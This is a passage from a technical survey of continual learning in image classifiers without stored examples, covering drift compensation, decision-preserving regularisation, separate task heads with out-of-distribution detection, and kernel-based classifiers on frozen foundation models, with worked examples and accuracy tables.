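### Whether a map fitted on new classes holds for old ones

All these methods assume that old images would have moved in the same way as the new images around them. The out-of-distribution account gives a reason to doubt this. Before the network is trained on wolves, they are out-of-distribution, so their mean lies near the middle of the old classes, and the old class means lie much further out. In the example, the tractor mean is twice as far from the centre as the most tractor-like wolf. A linear map can still be extrapolated to the tractor mean, but any error in the estimated change at that wolf doubles there. If the true change is nonlinear, the error could be larger.

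An earlier method, adversarial drift compensation (ADC), tries to fill this gap by slightly altering new images until their features in the old network lie close to a stored mean. It then measures how far the features of these altered images move in the updated network. The map no longer has to extrapolate as far, but an altered tulip image whose old features resemble a tractor's may not drift as a real tractor image would.

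Neural collapse in the new task would also make the estimate worse. If ten new classes collapsed completely, their features would vary in only nine directions. A linear map fitted to these images would send every old mean into the same nine directions, up to a constant shift. The estimate would then lose any differences between old classes that the real features still had in other directions. BiCyc includes a term, adapted from AdaGauss, that favours features that vary in every direction, which should help to prevent this.

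Xu and Krawczyk prove that old-class decisions stay stable if the maps' average errors are small on both old and new classes, but the learner can measure these errors only on new images. They describe their theory as valid on the data support, the region that the training features cover, which may not include the old classes. Their experiments provide more direct evidence. After the last CIFAR-100 task, they computed the true means of all 90 old classes from their images. BiCyc's estimates were closer to these means, on average, than those of LDC and AdaGauss. So maps fitted on new classes carry over to old ones to some extent, and more so when the maps are better.

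### Decision-preserving regularisation

In *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026) combine a penalty, a drift map and artificial features in a method they call decision-preserving regularisation (DPR). The penalty is meant to leave the network's choices among old classes unchanged while letting the rest of the features adapt.

Let δ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x) be the change in a new image's features, and let w_i be the old head's weight vectors for the K old classes. The difference between the logits of classes i and j changes by (w_i − w_j) · δ. Adding up the squares of these changes over all pairs gives

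(1/K) Σ_(i<j) ((w_i − w_j) · δ)² = ‖W_c δ‖²

where the rows of W_c are the weight vectors minus their average. A change that raises all the old logits equally costs nothing, because it doesn't affect which old class wins.

This penalty would weigh some directions much more than others, simply because the head's weights are larger there. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep only the directions. They find a set V of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the rows of W_c, and train the new classes with

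L = L_new + λ₁ ‖Vᵀδ‖² + λ₂ ‖(I − VVᵀ)δ‖²

In all the main runs, λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 0.01, so a change along the old head's directions is penalised 50 times as much as an equal change elsewhere. In the earlier example with wolf weights (0, 1) and fox weights (0, −1), V contains the single direction (0, 1). A change of (0, 0.3) alters the difference between the two logits by 0.6 and incurs a penalty of 0.045. A change of (0.3, 0) affects neither logit and incurs a penalty of 0.0009.

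If the old head has collapsed, V spans the old classes' active subspace. DPR then protects the directions that separate old classes and lets the new task use the directions that the old head doesn't use. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, V has at most 89 of the 512 dimensions. When the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are split into ten tasks, V can fill all 512 dimensions from the seventh task on. If it does, the penalty is the same in every direction, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

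L_new compares the new classes only with one another, through a temporary head, so training doesn't push down the old classes' logits. As in LwF, however, the penalty is computed only on new images. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it also protects the classification of old images, using Tiny-ImageNet split into ten tasks. They kept the old head fixed, let it choose only among old classes, and counted the old-class images that it classified correctly before each task but misclassified afterwards. These averaged 3.97% per task with DPR and 6.02% with a penalty of the same overall strength spread evenly over all directions. A constraint on new images can therefore limit changes on old ones, and it works better when it targets the old head's directions.

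The overall benefit of targeting is smaller than this suggests. With a retrained head, the average of old-class and new-class accuracy was 51.06% for DPR and 50.87% for the best evenly spread penalty tested.

#### The affine map and the artificial features

When the features have finished training, DPR fits a map from old features z to new features z′ of the form Az + b, by minimising

Σ_i ‖z′_i − (A z_i + b)‖² + ρ ‖A − I‖²

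over the new images. The solution has a closed form, so the learner needs no further rounds of training. It then updates every old class:

μ_c → A μ_c + b  and  Σ_c → A Σ_c Aᵀ

The ρ term pulls A towards the identity, so the map leaves features unchanged along any direction in which the new images show no variation. This treatment fits the theorem by Lanzillotta and colleagues if the direction lies outside the new active subspace and weight decay is negligible. It is wrong if training on the new classes has damaged old features along that direction, which the fading patterns in Masip and colleagues' transformer suggest can happen.

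In practice, the pull toward the identity is very weak, because ρ is only 0.001. Across 5,000 new images, a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction contributes 0.5 to the fit, 500 times as much as ρ. The map therefore stays close to the identity only in directions where the new images barely vary. In all other directions the new images determine the map, even if their variation is small and provides little information about old classes.

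Finally, the learner draws artificial features from the updated Gaussians and trains a head for all classes on these and the real new features. This head supplies V for the next task. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, criticise such sampling because most artificial features fall near the class mean, while the head needs examples near the boundaries. They also warn that the head can become biased towards new classes when it is trained on far more examples of them. DPR's formula gives the old classes as a group the same weight as the new classes as a group, so in task 10 each new class counts nine times as much as each old class. The resulting bias seems modest, at least on Tiny-ImageNet, where DPR averaged 49.6% on old classes and 52.6% on new ones.

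#### Which parts matter

Zhu and colleagues removed the components of DPR one at a time on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.31% |
| Without the extra penalty on the old head's directions | 41.40% |
| Without the penalty on other changes | 49.27% |
| Without the affine map | 46.95% |

Removing the directional penalty also makes the total penalty much weaker, so the ten-point drop mixes two effects. In a better comparison, which replaced V with the same number of random directions, accuracy fell from 51.04% to 46.42%. (The reference score is slightly below 51.31%, probably because this comparison used λ₂ = 0.02, which gave 51.04% in another test.) Choosing the right directions thus accounts for nearly five points, and most of the rest probably comes from the penalty's strength.

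The affine map adds more than four points, so it must describe the drift of old classes reasonably well. But when Xu and Krawczyk replaced BiCyc's small neural networks with linear maps, they lost 3.5 points with ten tasks and 4.2 with twenty, and concluded that drift differs from one region of feature space to another. Both results could be right, because DPR strongly limits changes in the old head's directions, and a linear map approximates small changes well. BiCyc lets the features move further as long as D can translate them back. It also uses 64 features instead of 512. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of map under the same penalty.

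### Accuracy without stored examples

The table gives final accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on each sequence, without a large first task to learn features from. SDC stands for semantic drift compensation.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 30.90% | 17.00% | 18.50% |
| LwF | 31.90% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| SDC | 40.60% | 32.30% | 29.50% |
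| LDC | 45.40% | 35.50% | 34.20% |
| ADC | 46.50% | 35.10% | 32.30% |
| BiCyc | 50.60% | 41.50% | 35.40% |
| DPR | 51.31% | 41.22% | 40.36% |

Moving from penalties alone to stored means with a drift estimate raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about nine points with ten tasks and about 15 with twenty. The differences between DPR and BiCyc on CIFAR-100 are smaller than the variation between runs in both settings, with BiCyc slightly ahead at twenty tasks. DPR clearly leads on larger datasets, reaching 42.31% on ImageNet-1K with ten tasks, compared with 38.48% for BiCyc.

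Some of these differences may come from training settings. Zhu and colleagues' figures for earlier methods are almost all identical to those Xu and Krawczyk had reported, and the two groups used different optimisers, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' ResNet-32 reached 40.6% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks when it stored 20 images per class, and 66.8% when it kept all the old data. Smith and colleagues got 69.9% from a ResNet-32 trained on all the data at once. The last two figures are the nearest available upper bounds for DPR, but DPR uses a ResNet-18, which is a larger network and could have a higher upper bound.

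The run that kept all the data but never compared classes across tasks scored 56.6%. It is a closer match for DPR, which also trains its features only within tasks. If the figures carried over to ResNet-18, about five points of DPR's shortfall would come from forgetting and inaccurate class summaries, and about ten from features that were never trained to tell the tasks apart.

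## Separate output heads and the problem of choosing between them

Most of the methods described so far use one head to choose among all the classes. A network can instead have a separate head for each task, each with its own softmax, so that tractors never compete with wolves during training and new images no longer push down the old classes' outputs. But the heads still share a feature map that keeps changing, and in class-incremental learning the network must also choose which head to use for each test image.

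### What separate heads change in the gradient

With separate heads, an image from task n enters the loss only through the logits of head n. If p_k is the probability that this head's softmax gives class k, then

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k  for the classes in head n

∂L/∂z_k = 0  for all other classes

Suppose a network has learned to classify wolves and foxes, and its next task contains tractors and tulips. The weight vectors of the two new classes start at zero. The network now sees an image of a tractor.

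| Class | Logit | Gradient with a shared head | Gradient with separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (old) | 2 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Fox (old) | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Tractor (new, correct) | 0 | −0.92 | −0.50 |
| Tulip (new) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With separate heads and no replay, an old head gets no gradient while the network trains on new classes. Weight decay still shrinks the head, but if decay also applies to the biases, it multiplies all the head's logits by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. Any new errors in that head must then come from changes in the features.

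The gradient on the features is now a sum over the new head's weight vectors only, so the suppressive term in Masip and colleagues' analysis disappears. But wolf and tractor images still pass through the same layers. Suppose the old head has weight vectors (2, 0, 0) for wolf and (0, 1, 0) for fox, and a wolf image has features (2, 0, 0), which give logits of 4 and 0. If training on tractors and tulips moves those features to (0.6, 1.4, 0), the logits become 1.2 and 1.4, and the unchanged head labels the wolf as a fox. The loss is computed without wolf images, so training doesn't correct this error. Davari and colleagues' finetuned network had separate heads and still lost most of its accuracy on task 1.

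### The geometry of several heads

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured neural collapse in networks with separate heads while replaying a small share of the old images. The classes within each head formed their own simplex, and the head's weight vectors lined up with it. The heads shared no common pattern, as the lengths of the centred means varied from task to task and the angles between classes of different tasks varied too.

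The loss doesn't constrain these angles. Suppose wolves and tractors both have average features (2, 0), while foxes and tulips both have (−2, 0). One head can separate wolves from foxes perfectly, and the other can separate tractors from tulips. The network makes no mistakes when it is given the task number, even though its average features don't distinguish wolves from tractors.

Separate heads also use fewer dimensions. One head's simplex spans K − 1 dimensions, so n heads together span at most n(K − 1), while a shared head can use up to nK − 1. For ten tasks of ten classes, the limits are 90 and 99. Lanzillotta and colleagues' measurements confirmed the lower limit, which they describe as a reduction in the rank of the feature space. Part of the reduction may come from how they define the centred means. With separate heads, they subtract each task's own average, which removes the nine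 independent differences between the ten task averages. Only a shared head has to learn those differences, because it must tell tasks apart.

In the replay experiments, the gap between shallow and deep forgetting was also smaller with separate heads. Each head chooses only among its own task's classes, so a class from a new task can't outscore an old one. Deep forgetting was lower too in the ten-dimensional variant, but Lanzillotta and colleagues fitted one probe per task for the separate heads and a single probe over all classes for the shared head. Some of the difference may therefore come from the separate heads' easier test rather than from better-preserved features.

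Without replay, only the newest head's classes show neural collapse. In the earlier measurements, old classes lost their average component in the active subspace S even with separate heads. The arrangement of their class means also breaks down, as it does with a shared head. After the second CIFAR-100 task, the class means of task 1 showed no simplex structure, so the old head's weight vectors no longer matched the features.

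The decay theorem requires a shared head's old weight vectors to lie in S, which is one of the objections to it. Separate heads remove this objection. Without replay, the old heads' vectors don't enter the loss, so they no longer need to lie in S.

### Splitting the prediction in two

Once the task number is missing at test time, the network needs some way to compare the heads. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, start from the assumption that every image belongs to exactly one class and every class to exactly one task. If class j belongs to task k, an image of class j is also an image of task k, and the product rule of probability gives

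P(class j | x) = P(class j | x, task k) · P(task k | x)

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is task-identity prediction. If the wolf head assigns a wolf image a 0.9 probability of being a wolf, and the probability that the image belongs to that head's task is 0.6, the overall probability of wolf is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Accuracies multiply in the same way only if the two kinds of error are independent. If they are, a system that picks the right class within the task for 90% of images and the right task for 60% would classify 54% correctly. If the errors are related, the result can be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

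The most probable class doesn't have to come from the most probable task. Suppose an image has a probability of 0.6 of belonging to the first task, whose head gives wolf a probability of 0.55, and 0.4 of belonging to the second, whose head gives tractor 0.95. Multiplying the task and class probabilities gives 0.33 for wolf and 0.38 for tractor, so a system that uses these products predicts a tractor. A system that first picks the most probable task predicts a wolf.

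### Task choice as out-of-distribution detection

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class is

H_class = H_within + H_task

In the wolf example, this is 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. The first theorem of Kim and colleagues follows: if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss is at most δ, the class-incremental loss is at most ε + δ. Conversely, since neither loss can be negative, if their sum is at most η, each is at most η.

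Another theorem connects task choice with OOD detection. In it, each task k has a detector that outputs a probability q_k that an image belongs to that task. The detector's loss is −log q_k on images of task k and −log(1 − q_k) on all other images.

Good task choice provides good detectors, because P(task k | x) can serve as q_k. If the correct task has a probability of 0.9, the others share the remaining 0.1, so no detector has a higher loss than the task choice itself. To go the other way, Kim and colleagues divide each detector's output by the sum of all of them:

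P(task k | x) = q_k / Σ_j q_j

If the detectors' losses are at most δ_k and the image belongs to task m, then

H_task ≤ e^(δ_m) · Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k))

The right-hand side goes to zero when all the detectors' losses do. But it adds up the errors of every detector, so the choice of task can get worse as tasks accumulate, even if each detector remains equally good. The table shows the probability of the correct task when every detector assigns a probability of 0.9 or 0.99 to the right answer.

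| Number of tasks | Detectors at 0.9 | Detectors at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good OOD detection are necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. They are sufficient because low losses on both guarantee a low overall loss. They are necessary because the output probabilities of any model with a low overall loss can be used to construct a good within-task predictor and a good OOD detector for each task. A network with one shared head can therefore meet both conditions without being designed for OOD detection.

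The theorems describe a trained model but, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, do not provide a way to train one without old images. They also concern cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and a model can classify most images correctly and still have a high loss if it is confidently wrong about a few.

### When class-incremental learning is possible in principle

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) ask whether a learner that sees one task at a time can approach the best possible performance on all the classes together as the amount of data grows. They first prove that learning every task well is not enough. For example, the network that gave wolves and tractors the same average features solves both tasks but fails when the task number is missing.

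They then require each task's model to reject images from outside the task as well as classify its own. If every task's model can learn to do this, class-incremental learning is possible too, under these assumptions:

- The tasks don't overlap, so no image belongs to two of them.
- Learning a new task does not damage the models of earlier tasks.
- OOD detection is itself learnable, which earlier work had proved under a compatibility condition.
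- The family of networks is rich enough to include one that makes no errors on all the tasks together.
- The loss on all the tasks together is bounded by the sum of the losses on each.

The result covers training in separate stages, not on a continuous stream with blurred boundaries between tasks. The guarantee also weakens as tasks accumulate. With T equally common tasks, the bound on the excess error is T times the per-task bound, so 1% per task becomes 10% for ten tasks.

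The result assumes that earlier models stay undamaged, which removes forgetting from the problem, so it does not apply to a finetuned network. It also does not contradict Lesort's impossibility argument, which does not cover learners that keep a model of the old data. The earlier models count as such a model, because a model that can distinguish wolves and foxes from everything else must contain some description of what they look like.

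### Keeping each task's model intact

Parameter isolation, one way to satisfy the no-damage assumption, reserves part of the network for each task and blocks later changes to that part. A widely used version is Hard Attention to the Task (HAT), which learns a mask along with the weights. The mask assigns each unit in a layer a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the unit's output by it. A steep sigmoid function pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1, so each unit is almost fully on or off. An extra loss term penalizes masks that leave many units on.

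Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that the masks prevent forgetting by stopping gradients, during later tasks, from reaching the units that earlier tasks relied on. The new task can still use those units' outputs, so learning tractors can benefit from features learned on wolves, but training cannot change the units. Another method, SupSup, finds a separate sub-network for each task inside a shared network.

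Wang, Guo and colleagues point out in *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* that this protection leaves fewer weights free after each task, so the classes in later tasks tend to be less well separated. Testing also takes more computation, because the network must process each image once per task, with a different mask each time.

With ten tasks, this produces ten feature vectors, φ₁(x) to φ₁₀(x), and it is useful if nine of them look unfamiliar. A wolf image should be out-of-distribution for the tractor model, because that indicates that another head should classify it. In the wolf model, the same image has the features it had when the network learned wolves.

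In a finetuned network, the wolf image is also out-of-distribution for the tractor task. This does no harm by itself, and it lets an isolated network choose the right head. But the finetuned network no longer has φ₁, so the wolf head receives features from a map trained on tractors, and no head recognises the image as belonging to its task.

The definition of OOD used so far concerns the average of a class, but choosing a head requires a score for each image. In the earlier example, the average wolf was orthogonal to S, yet the new head confidently assigned each individual wolf to a new class. The score must therefore be better than the highest softmax probability, which would have classified all these wolves as in-distribution.

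### How much a better detector helps

In 2022, Kim and colleagues combined HAT and SupSup with an OOD method called CSI. CSI uses contrastive learning to make the features of images from the same class more similar and those of other images less similar. It also treats rotated copies of images as different from the originals, which gives the network examples of unfamiliar inputs without using images from other tasks. At test time, the system picks the class with the highest logit across all the heads.

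The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with and without the task number. All the networks are ResNet-18s with twice the usual number of channels, trained from scratch. The last column divides the accuracy without the task number by the accuracy with it. This is the share of images classified correctly by the right head that are still classified correctly when the outputs of all the heads are compared.

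| Method | Stored images | Task number supplied | Task number missing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | None | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| SupSup | None | 87.9% | 44.6% | 51% |
| DER++ | 2,000 | 84.0% | 53.7% | 64% |
| HAT with CSI | None | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |
| SupSup with CSI | None | 93.0% | 65.1% | 70% |

HAT and SupSup almost eliminate forgetting within each task, but they still lose half of their correct answers when they have to choose between heads. Adding CSI improves both classification within each task and the choice between tasks, with most of the gain coming from the latter. Even with CSI, these isolated networks misclassify about 30% of the inputs they would get right if they were given the task.

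These results are much better than the 51% that DPR, the best method in the previous section's comparison, reached on the same sequence without stored images. The networks differ in width, and CSI uses heavier augmentation and combines several predictions per image, so isolation may explain only part of the gap. On the 20-task sequence, HAT with CSI needed 44.6 million parameters, although SupSup with CSI needed 11.6 million.

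Kim and colleagues suggest why CSI might help with classes the network never compared. Cross-entropy rewards only the features that separate the current classes. The network in Lesort's example told cats apart by colour, and it could do this without learning the shape of a cat. Distinguishing an image from its rotated copies requires more than colour, so the network may learn features that later help it reject dogs.

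### Scores on different scales

Kim and colleagues also tested whether better detection leads to higher accuracy in networks that are already trained. They applied ODIN, which slightly alters the input and rescales the logits before the softmax. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a random image from a task scores higher on that task's detector than a random image from another task. The table gives results for four of the nine methods they tested on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

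| Method | AUC before | AUC after ODIN | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupSup | 79.2% | 80.6% | 44.6% | 46.7% |
| DER++ | 86.0% | 88.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| BiC | 87.9% | 86.7% | 52.9% | 48.7% |
| LwF | 88.3% | 87.1% | 45.3% | 51.8% |

Accuracy moved in the same direction as AUC for every method except LwF. Before ODIN, LwF had the highest AUC of the nine methods, but its accuracy was well below that of BiC and DER++. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks, which ODIN's rescaling partly corrects.

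The AUC can't detect such a bias because it looks at one detector at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that even perfect detection for every task can lead to wrong predictions if the heads' outputs differ in size. Suppose two detectors give these scores:

| Detector | Images of its own task | All other images |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (wolves and foxes) | 3 | 1 |
| Task 2 (tractors and tulips) | 7 | 5 |

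Both detectors have an AUC of 100%. But a wolf image scores 3 on its own task's detector and 5 on the other task's, so the system sends it to the tractor head. This is consistent with the theorem of Kim and colleagues, where a detector's loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, and detectors with low losses must already share a common scale.

A learner with a few stored images can correct the scale by fitting a multiplier and an offset for each head. For HAT with CSI, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 65.2% on ten-task CIFAR-100 and from 45.7% to 51.7% on five-task Tiny-ImageNet. For SupSup with CSI, it made almost no difference on either sequence.

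Without stored images, the learner has to keep the heads' scores on similar scales during training. Wang and colleagues' DCNet protects old tasks with HAT masks and assigns each class a fixed direction at right angles to those of all other classes, including classes from other tasks. This sets the angles between classes from different tasks, which an ordinary loss with separate heads does not constrain. Later tasks have fewer free weights and their classes tend to form looser clusters, so DCNet trains them to cluster more tightly.

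Wang and colleagues support this design with an upper bound on how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images can differ. Moving the classes apart allows a larger difference but doesn't guarantee one, so their evidence for the method is mainly experimental. On a subset of ImageNet, they report an average improvement of 8.33% over the best recent method.

### Stored images as examples of other tasks

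An ordinary OOD detector has to reject anything outside its task. In class-incremental learning, the alternatives are known, because every test image belongs to one of the tasks so far. Lin and colleagues use this in a method called TPL (2023). TPL stores 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and uses them to estimate where the other tasks' features lie. Its score for task t is based on the likelihood ratio

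log p_t(x) − log p_rest(x)

where p_t is the density of task t's images and p_rest is that of all the other tasks' images. Suppose one image has a density of 0.3 under task 1 and 0.6 under the rest, and another has 0.1 and 0.01. A detector that knows only task 1 considers the first image more typical. The ratios are 0.5 and 10, so the second image is much more likely to belong to task 1.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test separates two known distributions better than one based on this ratio. Here the distributions are unknown, so TPL replaces both densities with distances between features. An image scores high for a task if its features are close to one of the task's class means, measured by Mahalanobis distance, and far from those of the nearest stored images of other tasks. TPL combines this score with the highest logit from the task's head so that a high value of either is enough to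 make the combined score high. A softmax over the tasks' combined scores then gives P(task | x), which TPL multiplies by the within-task probability.

Lin and colleagues trained small modules inside a pretrained vision transformer and protected them with HAT. Their method, TPL, reached 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, compared with 82.8% when training on all the data at once. They also tested each part of the score, averaging the results over five task sequences from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

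| Score for choosing the head | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain HAT | 63.4% |
| HAT with highest logit | 68.7% |
| HAT with likelihood ratio | 71.3% |
| Both combined | 76.2% |

Halving the number of stored images lowered the combined result by only 0.7 points. TPL uses the images to describe the other tasks, not to prevent forgetting, so a rough sample may be enough.

Stored images can also be used to train the detectors. ROW, which Kim and colleagues proposed with their learnability result, gives each task one head for classification and another for OOD detection. The detection head has an extra class for images from other tasks. No such images are available when the first task is learned, but later detectors are trained with stored images from every earlier task. To correct this imbalance, ROW retrains all the detection heads on the stored images after each task. It reached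 74.7% with the same kind of pretrained transformer and the same number of stored images as TPL.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, isolate a much smaller part of the network. Batch normalisation layers bring each channel's outputs to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift:

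q(z) = γ (z − mean) / spread + β

Zhou and colleagues freeze the convolutional layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 and give each task its own batch normalisation layers and head. These layers have about 15,000 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the convolutions. Changing γ and β can strengthen, weaken or shift existing features for a task, but cannot create new filters.

Each head has an extra "unknown" class, which the learner trains on stored images from other tasks. After every task, it retrains all the heads on a balanced set of stored images so that their "unknown" probabilities become comparable. At test time, the system picks the head with the lowest "unknown" probability and chooses only among that head's classes. TPL and ROW instead multiply the probability of each task by the probability of each class within it.

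With 2,000 stored images, this method reached 69.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, 0.3 points below MORE, an earlier method that uses masks to protect modules in a transformer and trains its heads to recognise stored images as OOD. On CUB200, which has 200 bird species, it reached 42.3% with two stored images per class. Choosing the right head may be harder on CUB200 because very similar species are spread across tasks, although classifying birds within a task is also difficult.

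### Choosing a head without stored images

*Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector that needs no training. Its method, BUILD, uses the same transformer and masked modules as MORE but trains each head only on its own task's images. It then computes an OOD score from the finished network. BUILD keeps class means and covariances, so it is exemplar-free in the sense used here.

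The choice of score matters because the highest softmax probability depends only on the differences between a head's logits, not on how high they are overall. Energy, another common score, uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials, so it reflects both. For example, logits of 6 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 2 and −4, but the logarithms of their summed exponentials are about 6.0 and 2.0. If unfamiliar images generally produce lower logits, energy can detect them when softmax cannot.

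Gupta and colleagues tested both scores with and without the Mahalanobis distance to the class means. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

| Score | BUILD (no stored images) | MORE (2,000 stored images) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 62.9% | 69.5% |
| Softmax with Mahalanobis distance | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| Energy | 69.4% | 4.7% |
| Energy with Mahalanobis distance | 73.5% | 51.4% |

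BUILD stores no images, and its best result is about three points higher than MORE's. MORE's 4.7% with the energy score is probably another case of heads on different scales. MORE retrains its old heads on stored images after each task, which could shift their overall logit levels, and the energy score is sensitive to such shifts.

The advantage did not hold on the longer sequence of 20 tasks, where BUILD's best result was 69.0% and MORE's was 69.9%. A variant of MORE that skips the retraining of old heads reached 71.8% with ten tasks and 70.3% with 20. Gupta and colleagues compared many combinations of scores and detectors on the test images, so the best result for each method is somewhat optimistic. BUILD's results depended less on finding the right score. Averaged over all 16 combinations, it was clearly ahead of both versions of MORE, with 67.8% on the ten-task sequence compared with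 56.5% for the variant and 46.3% for MORE.

The table compares results for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The transformers were pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes, chosen to exclude any that resemble the test classes. Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet-1K without this exclusion.

| Method | Stored images | Starting network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT with CSI | None | Untrained ResNet-18 | 63.3% |
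| SupSup with CSI | None | Untrained ResNet-18 | 65.1% |
| Task-specific batch normalisation | 2,000 | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 69.6% |
| BUILD | None | Pretrained transformer | 73.5% |
| ROW | 2,000 | Pretrained transformer | 74.7% |
| TPL | 2,000 | Pretrained transformer | 76.5% |

Among the methods that use a pretrained transformer, those that store 2,000 images score at most three points higher than BUILD. Pretraining seems to matter more. Averaged over the five sequences, TPL scored 76.2% with pretraining and 57.5% without it.

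## Pretrained and frozen feature extractors

Pretraining gives a network broad features before its first task, so it has fewer new features to learn later and may retain old classes better. Freezing those features prevents them from drifting, but the network must then rely on the distinctions it learned during pretraining.

### Why pretrained networks lose so little

Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting in their two pretrained networks, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on CUB200, even with very little replay. These networks still collapse, and on CUB200 a pretrained network approached the same regular arrangement as one trained from scratch, but much sooner.

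The network that collapsed sooner did not lose more of its old features, which suggests that neural collapse alone does not destroy them. The old classes of the pretrained ResNet-50 also lost their average component in the active subspace, as described earlier. Old classes can therefore be out-of-distribution by the geometric definition and still be easy to separate.

The out-of-distribution hypothesis can be consistent with this, because broad features may separate even classes the network never learned. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 89.3%, compared with 93.4% when the network was fine-tuned on all the classes together. If later tasks erased everything fine-tuning had added but left the original features intact, a probe would lose only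 about four points. Checking whether this explains the result of Lanzillotta and colleagues would require probing their networks before the first task.

Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining could also come from the gentler training of these networks, with fewer steps and lower learning rates.

### A classifier built from running statistics

Freezing the features takes this to its limit. Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2025) do so in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*. Their method, kernel linear discriminant analysis (KLDA), uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, only to turn each input into a feature vector h. The rest needs no gradient descent:

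1. Before the first task, the learner draws D = 5,000 random vectors ω_j from a Gaussian and 5,000 random shifts β_j between 0 and 2π. It never changes them.
2. It turns each feature vector h into a longer vector u with entries u_j = √(2/D) cos(ω_j · h + β_j).
3. For each new class c, it computes the mean μ_c of these vectors and their scatter T_c, the sum of (u − μ_c)(u − μ_c)ᵀ over the class's examples.
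4. It updates one covariance matrix for all classes, Σ ← (N_old Σ + T_c) / N, where N_old and N are the numbers of examples before and after adding the class.
5. At test time, it picks the class with the highest score, μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ u − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c.

The last step is the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) described earlier, rewritten as a linear score. The cosines in step 2, called random Fourier features, allow this linear rule to produce curved boundaries in the original feature space. Suppose there is a single feature, h, which is −1 for half the wolves, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all the foxes. Both class means are 0, so LDA cannot tell the classes apart. But cos(πh) is −1 for every wolf and 1 for every fox. KLDA draws thousands of frequencies at random instead of searching for useful ones like this. The random frequencies are drawn so that the dot product of two transformed vectors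 approximates a standard measure of similarity, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The order of the classes does not matter, because NΣ is the sum of the scatters T_c, and each class's mean and scatter depend only on its own examples. Suppose wolves have feature values of 1 and 3, foxes 6 and 8, and tractors 10 and 14. Their scatters are 2, 2 and 8. Leaving out the cosines, the shared variance develops as follows.

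| Order of learning | After one class | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, fox, tractor | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tractor, wolf, fox | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

The learner ends up with the same classifier it would have computed from all the data at once, so it has forgotten nothing. Accuracy on wolves can still fall as more classes compete and the shared covariance changes, but keeping the old images would not help. In the AnaCP experiments, plain LDA's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.00 across three random assignments of classes to tasks. KLDA's results varied slightly, presumably because its random vectors differed between runs.

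### Accuracy against joint training

Momeni, Mazumder and Liu compared KLDA with fine-tuning the whole foundation model on all the classes together. When they used the language model BART to classify user requests into 150 kinds, KLDA scored 95.9%, joint fine-tuning 95.3%, and fine-tuning on ten tasks in sequence 42.1%. The table shows image results with DINOv2 from this study and the AnaCP study.

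| Data | KLDA, original study | Joint, original study | KLDA, AnaCP study | Joint, AnaCP study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 83.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 88.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 89.9% |

The original KLDA study describes the method as comparable to joint training, the usual upper bound. Two of its three authors later worked on the AnaCP study, which raised that bound by training small added modules instead of all the weights. This widened the gap between KLDA and joint training on CIFAR-100 from 1.5 points to 4.7, so KLDA's apparent parity was partly due to a weak baseline.

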